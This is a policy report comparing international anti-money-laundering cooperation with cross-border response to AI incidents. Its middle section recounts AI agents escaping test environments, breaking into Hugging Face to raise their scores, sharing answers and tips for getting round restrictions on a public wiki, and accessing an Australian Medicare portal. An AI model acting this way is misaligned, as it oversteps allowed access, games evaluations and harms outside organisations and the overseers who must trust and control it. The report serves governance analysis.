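# What anti-money-laundering cooperation suggests for responding to AI incidents across borders

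## Why compare money laundering with AI incidents?

Money laundering means disguising the criminal origin of money so that someone can use it. Since 1989, governments have built an international system to fight it, with common rules, national agencies that exchange intelligence, and reviews of each country by experts from others. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. These incidents can also cross borders, as in 2026, when AI agents under test at American companies broke into the systems of outside organisations. No system of comparable reach exists for telling affected countries or organising a joint response, and several writers on AI policy have looked to the financial system for a model.

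A small example shows why laundering is hard for any one country to detect. Suppose a drug ring in Spain has €400,000 in cash. It records the cash as sales at three restaurants it owns, and the restaurants deposit it in a Spanish bank. The restaurants then pay a trading company in Singapore for kitchen equipment that it never ships. The trading company lends the money to the ringleader's cousin in Canada, who uses it to buy a flat.

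The Spanish bank sees busy restaurants with an overseas supplier. The bank in Singapore sees a small exporter that has made a loan, and the Canadian bank sees a buyer with a signed loan agreement. All of this looks ordinary. The drug dealing happened in Spain, the proof that the ovens never existed is in Singapore, and the one asset a court could seize is in Canada. A Spanish detective has no power to demand records in Singapore, and the police there have no victim and no reason to look. Christina Parajon Skinner calls such gaps informational blind spots in her chapter on financial bodies in *Global Governance* (2024), Microsoft's volume of case studies for AI policy. She cites a United Nations estimate that criminals launder the equivalent of 2 to 5% of the world's output each year.

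### The system in four parts

Common standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 group of large economies founded in 1989. Its 40 recommendations set out the laws and agencies a country should have, and each government writes them into its own law.

Banks and certain other businesses supply the raw information. They must check customers' identities, monitor their transactions and report suspicious ones to a national agency, the financial intelligence unit (FIU). *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026), a study of AI in financial surveillance, describes these duties.

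The units share intelligence through the Egmont Group, a network that began with a small number of agencies in 1995, according to FinCEN, the American unit. They use it largely for speed. The Egmont Group (2025) explains in a brochure that formal requests under legal-assistance treaties can be slow, and that informal exchange gives authorities a chance to step in before the assets are gone.

The FATF also uses peer reviews, which it calls mutual evaluations. Experts from other countries examine a country's laws and visit to see whether they work. The FATF publishes the results, along with lists of countries that fall short. The best known, the grey list, names countries under increased monitoring because of weaknesses they have agreed to fix.

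In the Spanish case, the system should work like this. A bank clerk notices that three small restaurants have bought enough ovens for a hotel and files a report. The Spanish unit asks its counterpart in Singapore about the trading company and learns of a loan to Canada. The Canadian unit then finds the flat. All three countries have such a unit because the standards require one, and the evaluations test whether the units do their work.

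### AI incidents and the response to them

The term "AI incident" is less settled. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025. They count both events that did harm and near misses, which could have done harm but didn't. They distinguish these from hazards, which are conditions in a system that might lead to an incident. For example, an AI coding tool's tendency to delete files is a hazard, and an incident occurs when the tool wipes a company's code. Legal definitions are narrower and vary by jurisdiction. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", while a 2023 Chinese regulation requires companies to report "illegal content", so the same event could be reportable in one jurisdiction but not the other.

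Incident response means detecting such an event, telling those who need to know, containing it, repairing the damage and learning from it. Suppose a German logistics firm rents an American developer's model to run an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. While looking for a shipping record, the agent finds a working password for a port operator in Brazil, logs in and deletes part of the operator's database. The port operator notices the missing records and suspects a criminal, while the German firm sees only that its task was finished. The developer could work out what happened from its logs but has no reason to check them.

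Detection here means that somebody in Brazil connects the loss with an AI system. The port or the Brazilian authorities must then work out whose system it was and reach the people at the developer who can suspend the account. The port restores its records from a backup. Learning, the slowest stage, means that the developer corrects the behaviour and that other ports and developers hear about it. Although a launderer hides on purpose and a misbehaving agent may not, the case is fairly similar to that of the Spanish ovens. Each of three countries has one piece of the evidence, and nobody has an obvious reason to look for the other two.

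Most AI regulation deals with an earlier moment. It covers the tests a developer must run before release, the amount of computing power that triggers extra duties, or the buyers who may have the best chips. Response begins when something has already gone wrong. The two overlap at the duty to report, and it is easy to mistake that duty for the whole of the response. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the American standards institute, separates three activities:

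- Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments, for the sake of prevention.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice, typically from a company to an authority, within a set time after the event.
- Incident response is the real-time work of containing an incident and recovering from it, and it involves the affected parties as well as the company's own staff.

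The slides list as a common pitfall the assumption that requiring reports can substitute for being able to respond. An authority that receives many reports but has no one to call cannot respond to them. The slides define response more narrowly than the five stages above, as beginning only after someone has identified the incident. The broader definition is more useful for cross-border cases, because the Brazilian port cannot contain anything until it learns whose agent was in its database.

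The financial system both regulates and responds. The FATF's standards and evaluations are regulation, because they shape what every country and every bank does all year round. The exchange between Madrid and Singapore is a response, because it concerns particular money that is moving now. Anyone who proposes an "FATF for AI" therefore has to say which of the two they want to copy.

### Who has drawn the comparison, and for what

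Most people who have compared AI governance with anti-money-laundering cooperation have had regulation in mind. In an early example, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketched an organisation that would set safety standards for the most capable systems, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. It cites the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a precedent for all three jobs. It places the FATF's monitoring between self-reporting by countries, as under the Paris climate agreement, and more intrusive inspections, which for AI might mean visiting large data centres much as the International Atomic Energy Agency visits nuclear sites. The FATF checks whether jurisdictions have adopted its rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. Ho and colleagues also value the FATF's influence on many states outside its full membership,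 which follow its standards because they see them as in their own interest. Their table of what international institutions could do for AI lists eight functions, from safety research to control over chips and other inputs, but doesn't include responding to incidents.

Skinner comes closer to incident response. She gives four purposes for the financial bodies: to stop risky business from moving to lax jurisdictions, to close blind spots, to build working relationships among officials that help in a crisis, and to press laggards through peer review and public shaming. Incident responders also worry about blind spots and crisis contacts. But she is writing about all financial regulators, including bank supervisors, and her lessons are for a possible global framework for AI safety standards. The editors at Microsoft likewise group the FATF with the bodies that define standards and codes of conduct.

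In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar is drawn to the FATF because it grew from a small club into a global one. The G7 launched its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and published principles and a code of conduct for developers that October, without China. The FATF also began with the G7, but its 40 members now include China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Shankar says more about incidents than the others do. He wants the new national AI safety institutes to learn from how FIUs cooperate, and he points to the Hiroshima principle that developers should share information and report incidents. He expects the institutes to carry out that principle together with sector-specific bodies, such as those in finance. He doesn't say how one institute would tell another about an incident in progress. He also doubts that the FATF's lists would carry over easily, because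 a listed country is hurt by losing investment, while an AI equivalent would have to restrict the country's access to advanced models or cloud computing.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies renting out very large amounts of computing power should act as gatekeepers, as banks do, by verifying their customers' identity, keeping records and reporting high-risk customers to the government. The proposal responds to a gap in American export controls, under which a Chinese firm that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one through the cloud. The paper describes the financial precedent in detail, including the Egmont Group, which had 166 member units at the time. However, the proposed reports concern who is training a powerful model, before anything has gone wrong, and the paper largely sets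 aside the use of finished models.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) widened the idea. It proposes that computing providers secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. The paper cites anti-money-laundering duties as one precedent, alongside those of airlines and telephone companies. It mentions incidents only briefly, saying that good records would help investigators trace an event to a customer afterwards. Such records would help the Brazilian port if someone in Brazil could get access to them.

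Two 2026 papers by Ansari apply ideas from financial regulation to the computing behind AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys ways to govern AI through chips and data centres, both for domestic compliance and for checking treaties. It borrows customer checks from finance, and warns that developers could divide a training run among several cloud companies, much as launderers use "structuring" to split a large transaction into pieces too small to report. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), published five months later, covers inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests. In it, Ansari compares three existing regimes (financial monitoring, drug safety surveillance and aviation safety reporting) and judges the financial one structurally closest, because it too watches huge numbers of small transactions through private intermediaries. He credits the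 FATF, the mutual evaluations and the Egmont Group with helping that regime survive cross-border evasion. For incident reporting, however, he draws on aviation rather than finance, citing its separation of reporting from liability and its independent accident investigators.

The wider literature shows the same split. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new international bodies and sorted them into seven models. They place the FATF under coordination of policy and regulation. A separate model, stabilisation and emergency response, has other institutions as its examples, including the Financial Stability Board, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, and Interpol, with its "red notice" alerts. They found relatively few proposals of this kind. Later work on emergencies has not drawn on the FATF either. *Advancing a Global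 Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes the emergency committee of the World Health Organization as its precedent for joint action in extreme cases, such as halting the deployment of a model in several countries at once.

Writers on incident reporting also mostly look to fields other than finance. Wei and Heim drew on nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and dams. The absence of finance doesn't show that they thought it a poor comparison, since they chose safety-critical industries and banking is not usually considered one. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) is the oddest case, because it proposes a global database of AI incidents within the financial sector but takes its lessons from hospitals and airlines.

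The financial system may have little to teach about responding to AI incidents. But outsiders may mainly see the FATF, which publishes its standards and lists, while financial intelligence units exchange information in confidence. Unlike a hospital reporting scheme, these units have long practice at passing sensitive information about private firms and their customers between governments. The FATF's record doesn't show whether that practice would help with AI incidents. Its success in getting countries to pass laws is evidence about standards, but only weak evidence about whether an official in one country will warn a counterpart in another outside office hours. A duty on developers to report, a confidential channel between governments, a power to act within hours and a public list of countries that fall short could each succeed or fail for different reasons, so the comparison has to be tested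 one part at a time.

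## What happened when AI incidents crossed borders in 2026, and who had to be told?

The Brazilian port is imaginary, but several real organisations were in its position in 2026. AI agents that American developers were training or testing got into outside systems, or overwhelmed them, in countries including Austria and Australia. Some of the people affected noticed quickly but could not tell whose agents they were, while others did not notice and heard about it months later. OpenAI's July breach became public first. Its earlier cases came out over the next two months, as the company and outside researchers reviewed the traces.

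### Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an unusually automated cyberattack had hit it over a weekend. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack. Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company had been testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software. The models got out of OpenAI's isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold related material, and broke in to raise their scores.

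Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, so the police had no suspect. OpenAI held the evidence that could have identified one, but may not have been looking for it. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitors agents on its coding platform but by default doesn't monitor the separate system on which it evaluates models, and that models had broken out of test environments before. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that safety experts who investigated found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and had let the training continue.

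After 21 July, OpenAI was fairly open about this breach. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that it published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. It also notified the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It was less open about whether there had been other breaches. Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask, and Ryan says the company refused to answer.

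### DseWiki

In one earlier incident, from 11 May to 2 July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German-language site for software developers that anyone could edit, to pass one another answers to timed research tasks and tips for getting round their restrictions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, reconciles the conflicting edit counts. Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki alone, of which 13,403 are in a public dataset. The researchers' figure of about 18,000 covers six wikis. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP story, puts all 18,000 on DseWiki, which seems to be a mistake.

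One of the wiki's moderators noticed the problem as it happened and spent every evening for weeks deleting pages by hand, removing at most about 100 a day while some 400 new ones appeared. The agents also replaced the home page with lists of links nine times. They described themselves as OpenAI's, but it is hard to say whom the moderator should have told. Posting on a wiki open to everybody is not obviously a crime, and a volunteer has no reason to suppose that a company in San Francisco would want to know.

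Outside researchers found the edits in late August, and OpenAI confirmed the story only after Reuters published it on 4 September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) relays Reuters' interviews with unnamed employees, who said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It did not say when it had learned of the episode, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. The wiki's owner began requiring a password for editing on the day of the Reuters story, after 25 years without one.

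Cornelißen found that the site, which most reports called German, runs on an Austrian collection of wikis belonging to Helmut Leitner of Graz. Leitner confirmed to the broadcaster ORF that DseWiki is his. Four of the six affected wikis share that installation. His confirmation establishes who runs the site but not necessarily where all the servers are, and the operator matters more here. A complaint about damage would naturally go to the Austrian police, and if OpenAI had wanted to inform a national regulator, the obvious one was in Vienna. An official in Berlin who relied on the reports of a "German website" would have lost some time before learning this. The border makes no difference to enforcement against OpenAI itself, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole Union.

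Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki episode to the AI Office. Nolan writes that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier mentions "an incident report" from OpenAI without specifying the incident. He may have meant the Hugging Face report, which would explain the conflict. Euractiv's account is probably right, since it is later and more specific.

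### RubyGems, Anthropic and Google

On 11 September, independent security researchers published an account of another case from May. They wrote that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. It is still unclear what the agents did, though even the researchers described only an attempt, with no known damage.

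Anthropic's disclosures began in April when, according to Booth, it revealed that an internal copy of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access. The company found out because the model emailed a researcher. More disclosures followed between July and September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed signs that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide what they did. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, says the case that interests the EU involved three outside organisations.

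Google's Gemini also broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Australia

The best evidence of how a warning passes between a developer and a foreign government is the almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to construct a timeline. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) collects the press reports that give the later dates on which Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, contacted others.

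- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gets into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data. In California it is still 18 June, the date the prime minister later gave.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally, after searching through billions of past runs.
- **10 September, 2.42 am:** OpenAI emails Services Australia about a "security vulnerability". The address is one where members of the public can report security flaws.
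- **11 September, 2.12 pm:** Staff find the email in their daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** Services Australia confirms that the flaw exists and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency.
- **19 September:** The news has by now reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- **22 September:** Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time.

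Australia thus heard about the breach 83 days after it happened, and its own AI Safety Institute heard nine days after that. Part of the delay was OpenAI's choice, because it wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account. It later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the Medicare portal was not the only government system involved.

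The email was partly to blame for how the staff responded. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and it said that an OpenAI model had found the flaw. But it arrived at the address where outsiders report bugs, and the staff treated it as another such report. They spent several days checking that the flaw was real. That would be sensible for an anonymous tip, but it was less sensible here because the company whose agent had used the flaw was offering to explain.

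### The reporting duties

Laws that require companies to report incidents with general-purpose AI are recent. As of July 2025, Wei and Heim found them only in China and the EU. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report a breakout.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, "as appropriate, to national competent authorities". The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out, an incident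 is serious only if it leads to actual harm of a listed kind.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic, specifies how many days "without undue delay" allows. The limits of two and fifteen days come from the Code, although Nolan attributes them to Article 55. The Code also sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that the Act's definition doesn't mention.

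| Rule | Applies from | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Duty to inform other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025; AI Office can enforce from 2 August 2026 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | None outside the EU |
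| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Published July 2025 | As in the Act, with serious cybersecurity breaches added to the timetable | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As in the Act | None outside the EU |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | None |
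| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | None |

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, or by someone stealing or tampering with its parameters. It also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, even if no harm results, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This last provision comes closest to the events of 2026.

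### Which cases the duties covered

In the United States, apparently no authority had to be told. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it. New York's law was not yet in force, and its definition would have given the same result. Alex Bores, who sponsored the law, said on X that the legislature's version would have required disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, and that the final text changed after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, expects that under such laws "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". These few cases cannot show whether such thresholds generally capture real incidents.

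American criminal law offers little help either. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta argue that no one is clearly responsible when an agent breaks in on its own during a test.

The European position is less settled. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Fischer and Presta are less sure that even the Hugging Face breach had to be. The Act's definition alone gives their doubts some support, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the damage is hard to describe as serious harm to property. The case for reporting is stronger if cybersecurity breaches count, as they do in the Commission's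 guidance and in the Code. But the guidance is not binding and the Code binds only its signatories, so a developer that had not signed the Code and read the Act narrowly could have left the same breach unreported.

The other cases fit less well. DseWiki's agents wrote on pages that anybody could edit, so it would be a stretch to call this a serious cybersecurity breach, despite the trouble it caused the moderator. At RubyGems, the researchers alleged only an attempt, and the Act requires an incident that has led to harm. Euractiv's headline says OpenAI failed to report "in accordance with" EU rules, though the article concedes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be. The article suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly, since it reported what looks like its worst incident and left out the lesser ones. That reading would be defensible, but it leaves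 the AI Office dependent on outsiders to learn about near misses, which could teach it the most for the least harm.

### The lawyers' argument that the Act does not reach tests

Some lawyers dispute that the Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) brought the dispute to wider notice, and Huxiu's commentary had set out the reasoning in early September. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, a "provider" is someone who places a model on the market, and placing on the market means supplying the model in the EU for the first time. On this reading, the duties for these models, including the duty to report serious incidents, begin only when a model is placed on the market. An agent that escapes from an internal test runs on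 a model that may never be placed on the market, so no duty has begun.

The commentary treats this as a flaw in the law, not a defence of the companies. The drafters had in mind a finished product whose risks come from its customers, and didn't anticipate a model that could cause problems abroad while its developer was still working on it.

The Act itself contains answers to the argument. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may come from "the development" of their models as well as from their sale and use, which would be odd if development were wholly outside the law. Article 2 generally exempts research and testing, but not tests in real-world conditions. That exception is of limited help to the Commission, because the Act defines such tests as planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody had planned these incidents. A better answer may lie in the Commission's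 guidelines, which treat all versions that a developer builds from one main training run as the same model. The duties would therefore have begun if the escaped agents ran on versions of a model already on the European market. If they ran on an entirely new model, the lawyers' reading is hard to rebut, at least for the duty to report.

No court has decided the point. In practice, the AI Office has gone ahead as though it has the power to ask.

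### What the AI Office has asked for

The duty to report has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. On the eve of that date, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers of general-purpose AI models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Huxiu reports that there were more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though the Commission has not published the list. The office also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

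The requests covered more than the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, said they covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found these insufficient.

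The Commission's public tone hardened. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Regnier on 11 September as saying that the Act is "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. It has not recalled any models so far, and a recall would do little about a model that exists only inside its developer's test environment.

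In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission had held enforcement powers for three months and the law required companies to report incidents, but it was still trying to establish how many there had been.

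### The gaps

Nothing in the table would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. California's emergency office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but foreign governments are not on the list. A developer could therefore report an incident to California and the EU on time, while the country with the damaged system and the organisation whose system it was learned of it from the newspapers. Data breach laws would seldom have required notification either, because most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data.

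A strict deadline would have been of limited help to Australia, because the deadlines in these laws generally run from when the developer learns of the incident. If OpenAI had been required to warn Canberra within 72 hours of 12 August, when it had the breach on record, the warning would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But the deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, during which nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the breach. Only better monitoring by the developer, or someone in Australia noticing the intrusion, could have done that.

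The nine days after the email are a separate problem, and an easier one to fix. Australia has an AI Safety Institute and a national cyber coordinator, but OpenAI wrote to neither. Nor was either one an AI incident unit, meaning a national office that receives reports of AI incidents and exchanges them with its counterparts abroad. If Australia had had such a unit, with a published address and staff on duty around the clock, the warning could have reached the right people that night. The wiki's moderator could have sent the puzzling log of edits to a similar unit in Vienna, which could have asked OpenAI whether the agents were its own, as they claimed.

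Even then, it would be hard to prove which developer an agent came from. Anyone can write "OpenAI" in a wiki post, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face evidently left nothing that identified their developer. GovAI's brief calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source, and for rules on which records developers must preserve. Without them, an incident unit that received a victim's complaint would have to ask every large developer and trust their answers.

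The brief also points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, companies that agents had breached, government testers and developers that chose to disclose. The known cases from 2026 are those that someone happened to find or decided to publish. They show that warnings arrived late or went to the wrong place, but not how many other organisations have blamed an ordinary hacker for an intrusion by an agent.

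## How did a body without a treaty get most countries to adopt the same rules?

Laws on reporting AI incidents differ from place to place, but rules on drug money were at least as uneven in the 1980s. The United States made money laundering a crime only in 1986, and many countries still had not. By 2023, 206 countries and territories had committed to a single set of standards, according to the FATF's annual report (2024). No treaty required them to do so, but a small group agreed on the rules first, and a public list later gave the others a reason to follow them.

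### From 16 members to some 200 jurisdictions

The FATF began with a short paragraph on drugs policy in the declaration of the G7's Paris summit in July 1989. The G7 asked a task force to assess what countries were already doing to keep launderers out of the banking system. *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012–2020*, a legal commentary, notes that because of this origin the FATF lacks the formal structure of most international organisations, and that its recommendations are not legally binding. The G7 countries and the European Commission brought in eight more countries: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. It helped that foreigners often kept money in two of them, Switzerland and Luxembourg. Rules that covered New York, London and Zurich already covered a large share of the world's banking.

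The group published its 40 recommendations in April 1990. Its members decide by consensus at plenary meetings, now held three times a year. Consensus made them slow to punish anyone. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) recounts that in the early years they could not even agree to publish a "white list" of countries with good controls. The members relied mainly on reviewing one another. They devised a procedure for warning, naming and possibly expelling a member, but only because Austria and Turkey had ignored the rules so openly.

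The FATF's informality proved useful after the attacks of September 2001. According to *When the FATF comes calling* (2024), a journal editorial, governments had meant the task force to be temporary, but it became permanent when the G8 (the G7 plus Russia) added terrorist financing to its work. Within two months of the attacks, the members agreed on eight special recommendations on terrorist financing. They later added a ninth, according to the FATF's *20 years*, a short official history. The FATF could make these changes at a meeting, whereas under a treaty governments would have had to negotiate an amendment and then ratify it one by one. In 2012 the FATF folded the special recommendations into the main set, which is why there are 40 again.

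The FATF has grown to 40 members, but most countries take part through one of nine regional bodies, which are associate members. A country joins the body for its region, commits to the FATF's standards and agrees to be evaluated by its neighbours. This arrangement lets the FATF extend its rules to almost the whole world while only a small number of governments have to agree on them.

### Getting on and off the grey list

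The FATF had existed for 11 years before it first listed countries and territories as "non-cooperative", naming more than 20 in 2000 and 2001. Case-Ruchala and Nance say the members suspended this process largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) strongly criticized it, and the last names came off in 2006. Since 2007 the FATF has based its lists on evaluations, and its two current lists date from 2010.

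In a guide to the process, the FATF (2025) describes roughly these steps:

1. A poor mutual evaluation sends the country into review.
2. The country has a one-year observation period in which to fix the problems, with help from the FATF and its regional body.
3. If it makes too little progress, a regional team drafts an action plan in consultation with the country, whose government makes a high-level political commitment to carry it out.
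4. The plenary puts the country on the grey list, and the country reports regularly on its progress.
5. When the country has completed the plan, the team visits to check that the reforms are real and likely to last.
6. The plenary removes the country from the list. Monitoring continues, and in time the next evaluation comes round.

A country that won't cooperate may end up on the black list, whose official name is "High-Risk Jurisdictions Subject to a Call for Action".

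Monaco has just been through all six steps. Moneyval, the regional body that covers much of Europe, published a critical evaluation of it in January 2023. Monaco did not make enough progress during the observation year, and the FATF put it on the grey list in June 2024. Two years later, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (Tanti, 2026) reported that the FATF had given the reforms preliminary approval but that the visit had not yet taken place. In mid-October, NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026) reported that Monaco was still listed. The plenary removed it on 30 October.

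Monaco spent 28 months on the list, and almost four years passed between its evaluation and its removal. That pace is reasonable for reforming courts and hiring investigators but too slow to warn anyone about an event in progress, so the listing procedure is a tool for regulation rather than incident response. The FATF's current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, has a somewhat tighter timetable. The FATF says countries will have three years to address the weaknesses that evaluators find, and the whole round should take six.

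The grey list had 22 names in June 2026, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). In October the plenary removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, leaving 18, among them Kenya, Kuwait, Venezuela, the British Virgin Islands and Vietnam. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) report in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that the FATF put Vietnam on notice over slow reform. The black list still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which reproduces a notice from the American FIU. The FATF calls for countermeasures, meaning restrictions on financial dealings, against Iran and North Korea, but only for enhanced checks on customers and transactions for Myanmar.

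### How a list becomes a penalty

The FATF does not ask for enhanced checks on countries on its grey list. The penalty for being listed comes from national regulators and banks. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026), which is typical of the milder responses, encourages firms to take the risks of grey-listed countries into account but acknowledges that the FATF has not called for enhanced checks.

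The European Union goes further by keeping its own list of high-risk countries. Banks, lawyers and accountants in the EU must apply extra checks to transactions involving those countries. The Commission takes account of the grey list when it revises the EU list (The Brussels Times, *EU revises high-risk countries list, adding Iraq while removing Algeria*, 2026). On 7 December it announced that it was removing Monaco and adding Iraq, Kuwait and Papua New Guinea, all three on the FATF's grey list.

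Britain has moved the other way. Since 30 June 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), a FATF listing makes enhanced checks compulsory only if the country is on the black list. The consequences of failing the common standards therefore depend partly on where the bank is. A bank in Paris with a client in Iraq will have to make extra checks by law, while a bank in London with the same client will have to make them only if it judges the risk to be high.

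Banks also act without any legal order. Suppose an importer in Nairobi wants to pay a supplier in dollars. Its Kenyan bank probably needs an account with a larger bank in New York, known as a correspondent bank, which passes the money on. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, reports that many banks keep country risk ratings in automated compliance systems and update them only when the FATF publishes its official statement. After a country is listed, the correspondent may ask more questions about each payment, lower its limits or suspend the whole relationship. It may earn little from the Kenyan account and fear a large fine if something goes wrong, so the cheapest option can be to close the account, which bankers call "de-risking".

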